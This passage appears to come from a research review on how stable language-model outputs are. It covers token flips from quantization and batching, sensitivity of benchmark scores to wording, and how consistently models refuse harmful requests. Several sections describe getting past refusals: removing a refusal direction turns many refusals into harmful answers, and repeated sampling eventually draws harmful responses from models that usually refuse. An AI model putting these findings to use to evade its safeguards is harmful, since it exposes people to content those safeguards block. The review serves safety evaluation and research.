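This matters when someone compares compressed models from different reports. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked whether the copy with the lower distance also had fewer flips. Across different models and texts, ranking by KL gave the wrong order in 10.8% of pairs, and ranking by total variation did so in 1.3%. For copies of the same model tested on the same text, the KL order was wrong in only 0.2% of pairs, so KL remains a good way to rank methods within one report.

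Flips and total variation are nearly equal as an empirical pattern, which depends on the model and the text. In a later test with criteria fixed in advance, the ratio between them fell to 0.91 for one new model on programming problems. When both models are available, Felicio recommends counting the flips, which takes no more computation than either distance.

### From changed tokens to changed answers

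A low flip rate per token can still change most long responses. If each token flips with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the batch experiment's rate of 0.19% per token, the chance of at least one flip is about 1% for 5 tokens and 85% for 1,000. A one-letter answer is therefore unlikely to change, but a page of reasoning will probably contain a flip.

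Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's later test can be used to check this formula. A fine-tuned version of their model had 197 flips in about 30,000 tokens, and its answers averaged 119 tokens. The formula predicts that 54% of the answers would change somewhere, and 53.8% did. The close match is partly luck, since answers differ in length and flips are not always independent. Felicio found that flips tend to cluster, in which case fewer answers change than the formula predicts.

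Tokens flip at similar rates in larger models. Chu and colleagues found that between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens flipped in five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, tested on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. They stopped counting at the first flip in each response, because after that the model is continuing a different text.

Many of these flips are harmless, as in the server-load test by Xin and colleagues. For example, a solution may add two numbers in a different order and reach the same total. A flip in a digit or a plus sign is riskier, so *Precision on Demand* (2026) counts flips in numbers and operators separately from flips in words and punctuation.

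Flip counts also don't show whether a model has become better or worse. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on GSM8K. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

Margins also help explain the flips that Dutta and colleagues found in 2024 despite stable accuracy scores. Flips were more common on hard tests, where models are less sure of their answers. One 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU but only 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. KL predicted these flips well, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU, which fits Felicio's finding that KL is reliable within a single benchmark. A GPT-4 judge also gave models with many flips clearly lower grades in a test of open-ended conversation, even though their benchmark accuracy had hardly changed.

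When a near-tie flips, the new token is usually one to which the model already gave a high probability, so a compressed model tends to make its old mistakes more often rather than make new ones. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that in AI agents that call software tools, the pattern of failures after quantization closely matched the pattern before it (a correlation of 0.97), and only 0.18% of failures were new. Gemma-4, for example, already tended to call tools that did not exist, and it did so more often after quantization.

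### Checking only the close calls

The software has already computed the logits, so it can calculate the margin with almost no extra computation and use it to decide which tokens to check. Chu and colleagues built MarginGate on this idea. MarginGate generates each token in the usual fast way and keeps it if the margin is above a threshold. If the margin is below the threshold, it recomputes that step with a fixed order of addition. When the two tokens differ, it keeps the recomputed one and replaces the matching entry in the model's working memory.

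The researchers found that small errors did not build up in the working memory until they caused a flip. If they had, skipping the other tokens would have been risky. In Llama-3.1-8B, the deviation stayed flat until the first flip and then jumped about fortyfold at that token, so repairing one entry was enough.

Each model's threshold is the lowest value that made every response repeatable on MATH500, out of several tried. The table compares the result with Gond and colleagues' LLM-42, which recomputes every token. The added time is relative to ordinary BF16 generation.

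| Model | Threshold (nats) | Tokens checked | Added time, MarginGate | Added time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

The method saves a lot of time for three of the models and almost none for Qwen2.5-7B. For the DeepSeek model, it is slower than checking everything. Part of the added time comes from regenerating text after a correction, which the prototype must do because current serving programs do not support replacing a single memory entry.

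Most of the checks are needed only to catch a few rare flips. For Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold of 0.5 made 97.5% of responses repeatable while checking 4.1% of tokens. Making the remaining 2.5% repeatable took more than four times as many checks. The researchers estimated from sample prompts that a threshold of 1.8 should be enough, but some responses changed even at 2.0. Since nobody knows the largest possible shift in advance, a threshold that worked on one set of prompts might miss a flip on another.

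### Training for wider margins

Another option is to train the model so that it has fewer near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = max(0, m − g)

The penalty is zero when the margin g is at least m and grows as g shrinks below m. It applies to the model's top two tokens, whether or not either is correct. An earlier version was meant to widen the correct token's lead, but it created new near-ties by pulling low-ranked correct tokens up towards the top token.

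They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured shifts, reasoning that one logit could fall by that amount while the other rose by it. But they had measured shifts in the margin itself, which already combine both movements, so the flip condition does not require the factor of two. This value of m still worked well in practice, giving the best trade-off between reducing near-ties and preserving text prediction quality in four of six small models.

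Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had 128 flips after training with the penalty, compared with 197 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems. The share of answers that changed with batch size was also lower, at 38.1% compared with 53.8%, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips still had a typical margin of 0.125, because training had reduced the number of near-ties but not the size of the rounding errors, so a system like MarginGate would still need a similar threshold.

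The benefit of wider-margin training did not extend to programming problems, and all the trained models had half a billion parameters or fewer. These losses make wider-margin training a poor substitute for fixing the arithmetic when results must be repeatable.

### The margin between refusing and complying

The same reasoning should apply to refusals. Refusals usually start with words such as "I'm sorry", and compliant answers with words such as "Sure" or "Here", so the relevant margin is between these two groups of openings.

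Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, define it for the first token of the response:

G = log Σ exp(zᵢ) over refusal openings − log Σ exp(zⱼ) over compliance openings

G is the logarithm of the ratio between the total probability of the refusal openings and that of the compliance openings. A positive value means the model leans towards refusing. If the only openings in the two groups are "Sorry", with a logit of 2.0, and "Sure", with a logit of 1.9, G is 0.1, the same as the ordinary margin.

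With more openings, the two margins can differ. Suppose "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" are nearly tied at the top and "Sure" is far behind. The ordinary margin is tiny, so the first token could easily change, but the model would refuse either way. Now suppose three refusal openings each have a logit of 1.5 and "Sure" has 2.0. The refusal openings are together more probable than "Sure", which makes G about 0.6, but greedy decoding still picks "Sure" because it has the highest logit of any single token.

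Foo and Lee studied models that take spoken requests. In 180 responses from Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model, the sign of G agreed with labels based on the full text 81% of the time, rising to 97% when G was more than 3 nats from zero. Agreement was 70% for a group of 60 responses that the researchers had produced by altering the model, in which G was near zero. The first token is thus a less reliable guide to the full response in borderline cases, which are the most likely to flip.

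They also lowered G on purpose by removing a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal. The average drop was similar in four models, but the effect on their responses was not:

| Model | Average G before | Change in G | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |

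The drop was larger than the original margin in Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral, and many of their refusals turned into harmful answers. In the other two models, the drop was smaller than the margin, and few or no refusals changed this way. The flip condition would predict this pattern. But the first two columns come from separate runs, so they do not give the margins of the particular responses that changed, and four models are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

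The first-token margin is weak partly because the first token doesn't always determine whether a model refuses. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* shows refusals in which "sorry" is the third token and the word that declines, such as "cannot", is the seventh. A reply that starts with "I'm" could also continue with "happy to help". Measuring a longer opening does not fully solve the problem. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would begin with "I can't". When a refused prompt was compared with an answered one, this probability was higher for the refused prompt only 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

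A third approach compares whole responses. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts the log-probability of a complete helpful reply from that of a complete refusal. The difference takes later words into account, but it depends on the two replies chosen. As in likelihood scoring, a short refusal also tends to have a higher raw total than a long helpful reply. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same pair of replies than for predicting what either will write.

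It is an inference that refusals with small margins are the ones that flip under rounding noise, since the closest studies use other margins or make larger changes. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that when a model began to refuse some harmless prompts after an intervention, those prompts were closer to a safety classifier's decision boundary than the ones it still answered. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, attribute sudden losses of refusals after quantization to narrow margins, but these margins are in the model's internal activity, not between opening words.

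If the inference is right, rounding should rarely reverse a clear refusal. In Chu and colleagues' measurements of Qwen2.5-7B, batching typically moved the most affected of the top 50 logits by 1.7 nats. That could lower G by at most 3.3, which is less than the average G of 6.85 that Qwen2.5-Omni, a related model, had on harmful requests. The largest shift they measured was 4.2 nats, which could in principle reverse even an average refusal, but only if it moved the two groups of openings in opposite directions. Requests on the border between safe and unsafe have a much smaller margin, so a typical shift could be enough to reverse a refusal.

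## How much do benchmark scores move when the wording or format changes?

Rewording or reformatting a test can move its score by less than a point or by more than 40. The size of the change depends on the model, how testers read its answers and which scores they compare.

The best-known large figure comes from Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who in 2023 varied parts of the prompt that don't affect the task, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. The largest gap they found between two formats with the same meaning was 76 percentage points, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026). That figure is the maximum over many tasks, so it doesn't show how large the gap is on a typical task.

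### One character between examples

Many benchmarks show the model a few solved questions, with a separator between them, before the real one. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break, and changed nothing else. The table shows accuracy on MMLU. The spread is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst separators, and the last column gives the spread when the prompt included a line stating which separator to expect.

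| Model | Average | Standard deviation | Spread | Spread with separator named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 | 3.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 5.7 | 23.5 | 15.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.4 | 6.0 | 29.4 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 | 4.1 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.3 | 8.8 | 45.6 | not tested |

The standard deviations are much smaller than the spreads because only a few separators produced unusually low or high scores. GPT-4o scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the 30 separators. Its spread is 45.6 points because its score fell to 33% with the question mark. The exclamation mark was among its three worst separators, at 61%, but it was the best for Qwen, Gemma and the larger Llama.

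Changing the separator also changed which model scored highest. With a line break, the three smaller open models were within about 2 points of each other, and Gemma came first. With an exclamation mark, Qwen led Gemma by 5 points and Llama by 17. According to the paper's abstract, a tester can put any model in the lead by choosing the separator, but Llama-3.1-8B never comes first in the paper's full MMLU results. Qwen comes first with 25 separators and Gemma with five.

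Naming the separator in the prompt raised average scores by 14 points for Qwen and by about 3 for the two Llama models, but only Qwen's MMLU score became clearly more stable. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it raised the smaller Llama's average from 30% to 58% but widened its spread from 29 points to 46, because most separators worked much better while the underscore still gave 28%.

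Su and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of keys and values and asked for the value of one key. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Replacing a space with a line break increased the relevant key's influence on the model's output by 25%. The separator can therefore affect how well a model finds information in its prompt.

Not every model is this sensitive. After ordinary fine-tuning on a public instruction dataset, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU across all 30 separators. That is well above the averages of the three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which suggests that those models' scores understated their ability. The researchers do not report the small model's spread before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the training made it stable.

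### What a span of 75 points compares

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded 500 problems from each of GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of harder mathematics problems. One language model wrote new versions of each problem, and a second discarded versions whose correct answer had changed, leaving about 20 per problem. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters then answered the original and every remaining version at temperature 0, and a third language model judged the answers.

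The researchers report that accuracy spans 74.7 points on average. This is the gap between two counts:

- the best case, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least one wording;
- the worst case, the share that it gets right in every wording.

For example, Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems. Its best case was 99.2% and its worst 38.2%, a span of 61 points. The average of 74.7 covers all 24 model-benchmark combinations.

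No single version of a test would produce either count, because each picks the most or least favourable wording separately for every problem. If a model gets 20 of 21 wordings right, the worst case still counts the problem as a failure. Suppose a model answers each wording correctly with probability p, independently of the others. With k wordings,

worst case = pᵏ

best case = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.95 and k = 20, the worst case is 36% and the best case is almost 100%. That is a span of 64 points, even though every version of the test would give a score of about 95%. In practice the span is narrower, because a model that fails one wording of a problem is more likely to fail another, so its answers are not independent. The span still grows as testers add wordings, so readers cannot directly compare spans from studies that use different numbers of wordings.

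A typical user asks a question once, in one wording, so how often a single rewording changes whether the answer is right is a better guide to what they will see. Thakur and colleagues found that 67.2% of problems flipped between right and wrong in at least one wording, and that a single randomly chosen rewording revealed about 30% of those problems. One rewording therefore changed the result on roughly one problem in five. The total score changes less because some flips are gains, which offset losses.

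The effect also depends on the type of change. Adding spaces or line breaks turned 11.7% of right answers wrong, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. Ordinary users are more likely to add a stray space than to split a problem up this way. Rounding noise may account for a small part of the 11.7%.

The researchers also conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because these models lose far more right answers than they gain when the wording changes. Much of this imbalance is due to their high starting scores, since a model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points but can lose up to 95.

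Some of the new versions may also have changed the task, and no human checked them. When the researchers used other models to write, check and judge, the average span fell to between 60 and 62 points, although the models stayed in nearly the same order of fragility. In the paper's abridged example of splitting a problem into questions, the questions are about the thickness of several books, but the text gives no measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which was correct if the full version also left out the measurements.

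The types of rewording that lowered scores the most were largely the same across the eight models. Thakur and colleagues take this to mean that some phrasings are harder for every model, but faulty rewordings would produce the same pattern.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how testers score answers. Developers train models on instructions in many formats, so a new template is unlikely to make a model lose knowledge. But it can change how the model expresses its answer, and a rigid scoring program will then mark some correct answers wrong.

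The study gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates, which differed in their instructions, their option labels and the way they asked for the answer. It scored the responses once with conventional methods (likelihood scoring for multiple-choice tests and text-matching rules for most other tests) and once with a judge that saw the question, the correct answer and the response.

The difference was largest for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. With likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates. The standard deviation was 28 points with likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

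The next table shows how similar the model rankings were across templates. A rank correlation of 1 means that the ranking was the same under every template. The last column gives the share of questions that one model got right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. Human graders checked its answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Same result under all 12 templates |
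|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The conventional scoring program for MATH recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the Gemini judge's. The instability therefore seems to come from rigid scoring rather than from automatic scoring in general. Judges can be sensitive to their own instructions, but replacing the Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge.

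Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, also found that the gap between two models' scores can depend on the scoring method. They trained one model from scratch on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both training sets contained the same facts. They then tested each model on ARC-Easy in its own language. At 1 billion parameters, the English model scored 5.3 points higher under likelihood scoring, and correcting for answer length widened the gap to between 5.9 and 8.0 points. When the models wrote out their answers instead, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

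Their explanation is that likelihood scoring rewards a model for finding the exact wording of an answer familiar. A model that has read mostly Brazilian Portuguese may prefer "ônibus" to "autocarro", although both mean "bus". Their method, ParaEval, writes up to five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong, and scores each option by its most probable version:

sᵢ = maxⱼ log P(aᵢⱼ | q)

Here q is the question and aᵢⱼ is version j of option i. The model's answer is the option with the highest s. Across the benchmarks tested, this scoring method reduced the false gap between the matched models from more than 2 points to less than 1.

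It is important to paraphrase the wrong options too. When the researchers paraphrased only the right answers, accuracy rose by about 8 points for the smallest English model and 14 for the larger ones. Some rise was inevitable, because the most probable of several versions can never score lower than the original, so not all of it can be attributed to hidden knowledge.

#### Does scoring explain the separator result?

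The scoring method may explain a good part of the variation. Su and colleagues scored all the open models by likelihood, and Gemma's accuracy under that method ranged from 25% to 90% in the test by Hua and colleagues.

Likelihood scoring cannot explain GPT-4o's drop to 33%, because the researchers had to score that model's generated text, but rigid answer matching might. The standard program failed to read GPT-4o's answers, so they wrote a new text pattern. It matches a letter at the start of the reply or directly after a word such as "answer" or "option", so a reply that gives the right option without its letter counts as wrong. If the question mark led GPT-4o to reply in another style, its score would fall even though its answers were just as good.

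Other results suggest that scoring does not fully explain the swings. The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model had a spread of only about one point under the same likelihood scoring. The separator also changed how strongly the relevant key influenced Llama's output. Neither group ran the direct test, which would be to collect written answers with all 30 separators and have a judge grade them.

The scoring method explains large swings in total scores better than it explains flips in single answers. When Hua and colleagues had people check the answers, 27% of questions did not get the same result under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Thakur and colleagues used a judge that accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer and still found many flips.

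### Are current reasoning models steadier?

On one test they barely react to changes in the instructions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Each model saw every question with three kinds of prompt:

- a plain request for the answer;
- a long instruction to act as an expert instructor and eliminate the wrong options one by one;
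- an instruction to reply with a single letter.

Ku also shuffled the answer options in a separate run with the plain prompt. In the last column below, "lost" answers were right only in the original order, and "gained" answers were right only after shuffling.

| Model | Plain | Expert | Letter only | Lost / gained after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 3 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 5 / 6 |
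| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 4 / 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 14 / 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 17 / 15 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 32 / 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 150 / 158 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 130 / 129 |

Ku backs this up with equivalence tests, which can support the claim that two rates differ by less than a stated margin. With a margin of 2 points, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine comparisons between prompts. The two smallest models passed none, because their answers varied too much for the test to rule out a difference of 2 points or more.

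A shorter test would have made the choice of prompt look more important. On 77 questions from the April 2025 exam, the distilled Llama model scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts, a gap of 17 points. That gap was probably due to chance, because the model's best and worst prompts differed by only 1.5 points on the 1,037 questions.

The results have two limits. Scores near 100% leave little room for change, and Ku altered the instructions but never the questions. When researchers alter the questions, recent models look less steady. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied four groups of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks and asked the models to reply with a letter. For each group they took the most harmful variant and averaged the loss of accuracy over the benchmarks, in percentage points:

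| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal thinking | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller open ones, and their figures support this for damaged words in the prompt. But extra characters around the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score more than ten times as much as Claude's or GPT-5's. These figures are for the worst variant in each group, so the typical loss is smaller. Still, a single change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

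More thinking does not necessarily help a model handle typing errors. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of several benchmarks. Mistyped letters lowered accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points with thinking switched on and about 9 points in standard mode. The gap between the two modes is uncertain with so few questions, but both losses are large for a model that scored up to 97% on the clean versions.

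Examples in the prompt can still mislead a frontier model. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in a legal classification task when the prompt used the benchmark's standard format with solved examples, although "yes" was correct for about half of them. With a simpler prompt, the model answered "yes" 45.5% of the time. Someone who ran only the standard prompt might have concluded that GPT-5.4 could not do the task.

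Reasoning models' scores therefore seem steady when a clear question comes with different instructions, at least on tests that are easy for them. Their scores are less steady when the question contains errors or the format of the examples misleads them.

### Stable scores and unstable answers

Reordering the options, like compressing a model, can change many answers while barely changing the score. In Ku's shuffling test, QwQ-32B scored 93.2% before and after the shuffle, but 32 right answers became wrong and 32 wrong answers became right. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model's score rose by less than a point, although 308 of its 1,037 results changed.

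These changes may have come from random sampling rather than shuffling. When Ku sampled five answers to each unchanged question, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of questions, while GPT-5 did so on 93%. A fair test of rewording therefore needs repeated runs of the original wording for comparison.

Romanou and colleagues separate stable scores from stable answers mathematically. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings in which a model gets question i right. The total variance in correctness has two parts:

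Var(Y) = Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term is large when a model always gets some questions right and others wrong, and the second is large when it gets the same question right only some of the time. Suppose two models both score 80% in every wording. If one always gets the same 80% of questions right, its second term is zero. If the other gets every question right in 80% of wordings, all of its variance comes from the second term. The two models have the same benchmark score, but a user could rely on the first for any question it had already answered correctly.

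For some of the models they tested, the second term made up as much as half the variance. They ran each prompt only once, so that share includes some random variation between runs.

One wording is also rarely best for every question. Sadrieh found that the interaction between wording and question explained 54% of the variability in per-question results, on average over four open models. Even with the template that has the highest average score, a model will therefore get some questions wrong that it would have answered correctly with another template.

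#### What happens to answers a model already knows

In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) designed a test to separate the effects of wording from what models know. They asked nine models whether mathematical theorems, which a proof-checking program had verified, were true. They then reworded the theorems in up to eight ways. The table gives the share of reworded statements that four chat models got wrong, on average, for 50 theorems.

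| Type of rewording | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logical connective | "if and only if" becomes "exactly when" | 22.2% |
| Definition written out | "prime" becomes "has exactly two divisors" | 8.7% |
| Order of a comparison | √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x | 8.3% |
| Equivalent mathematical terms | the same fact in another vocabulary | 7.3% |
| Word choice | a synonym | 5.3% |
| Active or passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" | 5.2% |
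| Quantifier | another way to say "for every" | 4.0% |
| Notation | "n mod n" becomes "n % n" | 4.0% |

The models had trouble with different types of change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the reordered comparisons and GPT-4o failed none, but GPT-4o did slightly worse than Claude when definitions were written out. These samples are small, and Claude failed only 8.3% of the reordered comparisons in the larger set of 103 theorems.

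The high figure for connectives is partly due to errors in the test. The researchers inspected 15 of the connective rewordings and found that seven had changed the meaning. For example, under one theorem, a number that divides two others also divides their sum. The reworded version was that a number divides a sum "exactly when" it divides each part, which is false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. Without the faulty items, the failure rate was about 11%.

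They found these errors by looking for rewordings that most models failed after passing the original. The same method flagged 4 of 129 rewordings in MathCheck, a published benchmark. Removing those 4 moved GPT-4o from second to fourth among four models, because it had given the expected answer to most of the faulty questions. The method would also be useful for checking the rewordings in *The Wording Effect*.

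To control for differences in knowledge, Thomas and Thomas looked only at the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 got at least one valid rewording wrong for 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. In the larger set, the figures were 9.5% and 41.7%.

Random sampling explains little of this. The researchers asked for eight answers to each wording at temperature 0.7 and called a flip systematic if the model was right in at most a quarter of them. Claude Haiku had flips on 37.5% of known theorems and systematic flips on 35.4%. With 50 theorems, the differences between most of the other models were too small to rank them.

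Rewording a question is less likely to turn a right answer wrong when the model was confident, but it still can. Thakur and colleagues grouped right answers by the average probability the model had given to the tokens it wrote. Rewording turned 38.1% of the least confident answers wrong and 18.5% of the most confident ones. Unlike rounding noise, a new wording can therefore reverse an answer even when the model's top choices were not close.

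### A short instruction in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how a small prompt change affected Claude Code, the company's widely used programming assistant, in April 2026. Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. To shorten its output, engineers added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail.

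The company tested the system prompt instruction internally for several weeks, saw no decline on its usual set of evaluations, and released it on 16 April. After users complained about quality, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

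The instruction was only one cause of the complaints, which had begun in early March. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, and on 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. The 3% figure comes from a single evaluation, and Anthropic gives no margin of error for it.

This instruction was meant to change only the output's length, while a new separator isn't meant to change the output at all. The engineers had tested for a loss of quality, but the evaluations they chose did not detect it. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

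## How stable are refusals when the same prompt is sampled again?

At any temperature above 0, a model that refuses a request once may answer it on the next try. Each prompt therefore has a probability of refusal, and a single response gives only a rough estimate of it.

### The arithmetic of asking again

Suppose a model answers a harmful prompt with probability c on any one try at a fixed temperature. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one answer in n tries is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ, the same formula as for token flips.

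Suppose the model has a probability c = 5% of answering the prompt each time it is sampled. A test that samples one response will show a refusal 95% of the time. The chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% with ten samples and 95% with 60.

A short run of refusals is also weak evidence that a model will refuse consistently. A model that answers 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of refusing ten times in a row. As a rule of thumb, if a model refuses n times and never answers, the 95% upper limit on c, its chance of answering, is about 3/n. Showing that c is below 1% therefore takes about 300 refusals with no answers.

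As with benchmark accuracy, models with the same average refusal rate can behave very differently on individual prompts. Suppose a model answers 5% of the time on average and each prompt is sampled ten times. The model would answer at least once on 40% of prompts if every prompt had the same 5% chance of an answer, but on only 5% of prompts if it always answered the same ones and refused the rest.

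In the tests for *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Qwen2.5-7B sampled at temperature 1 failed to refuse about 5.5% of the time on prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding. If every prompt had had that same chance, 43% of them would have produced at least one non-refusal in ten samples, but only 17% did. About a sixth of the prompts therefore produced nearly all the changes, and the model failed to refuse those prompts in roughly a third of the samples.

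Small open models answer many requests that they seem to refuse, if they are sampled enough times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusals). For each request, they took one greedy response and then 10,000 samples at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

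| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected the models' ranking. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples.

With this many samples per request, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge made mistakes less often than that. If its error rate was the same for every model, false alarms could explain the flags on at most 17.9% of requests.

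### Twenty responses to each of 876 prompts

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; revised October 2026) measured how often refusal decisions change in ordinary testing. It tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), giving 20 responses per prompt from each model and 70,080 in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

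Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's responses that have its most common label:

SSI = (count of the most common label) / (number of responses)

The labels for one request for a copyrighted passage were 10 refusals, 7 partial compliances and 3 full compliances, so the index was 10/20 = 0.5. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model.

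A prompt scores 1 whether the model refuses it all 20 times or answers it all 20 times, so a high index does not mean that a model is safe. Gemma 3 12B had the highest average index of the four models and the lowest refusal rate.

The next table gives the share of prompts whose label flipped at least once.

| Model | All 20 responses | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
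| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 81.3% |

The study's headline range of 18% to 28% comes from the first column of figures, which compares 20 responses across four temperatures. Each single-temperature column compares only five responses, so there are fewer chances for one to differ from the rest. Most services run a model at one temperature, so the single-temperature columns are closer to what a user would see.

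Larsen also asked how often a small sample gives the same label as the full set. This part covers only Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge.

| Responses sampled | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
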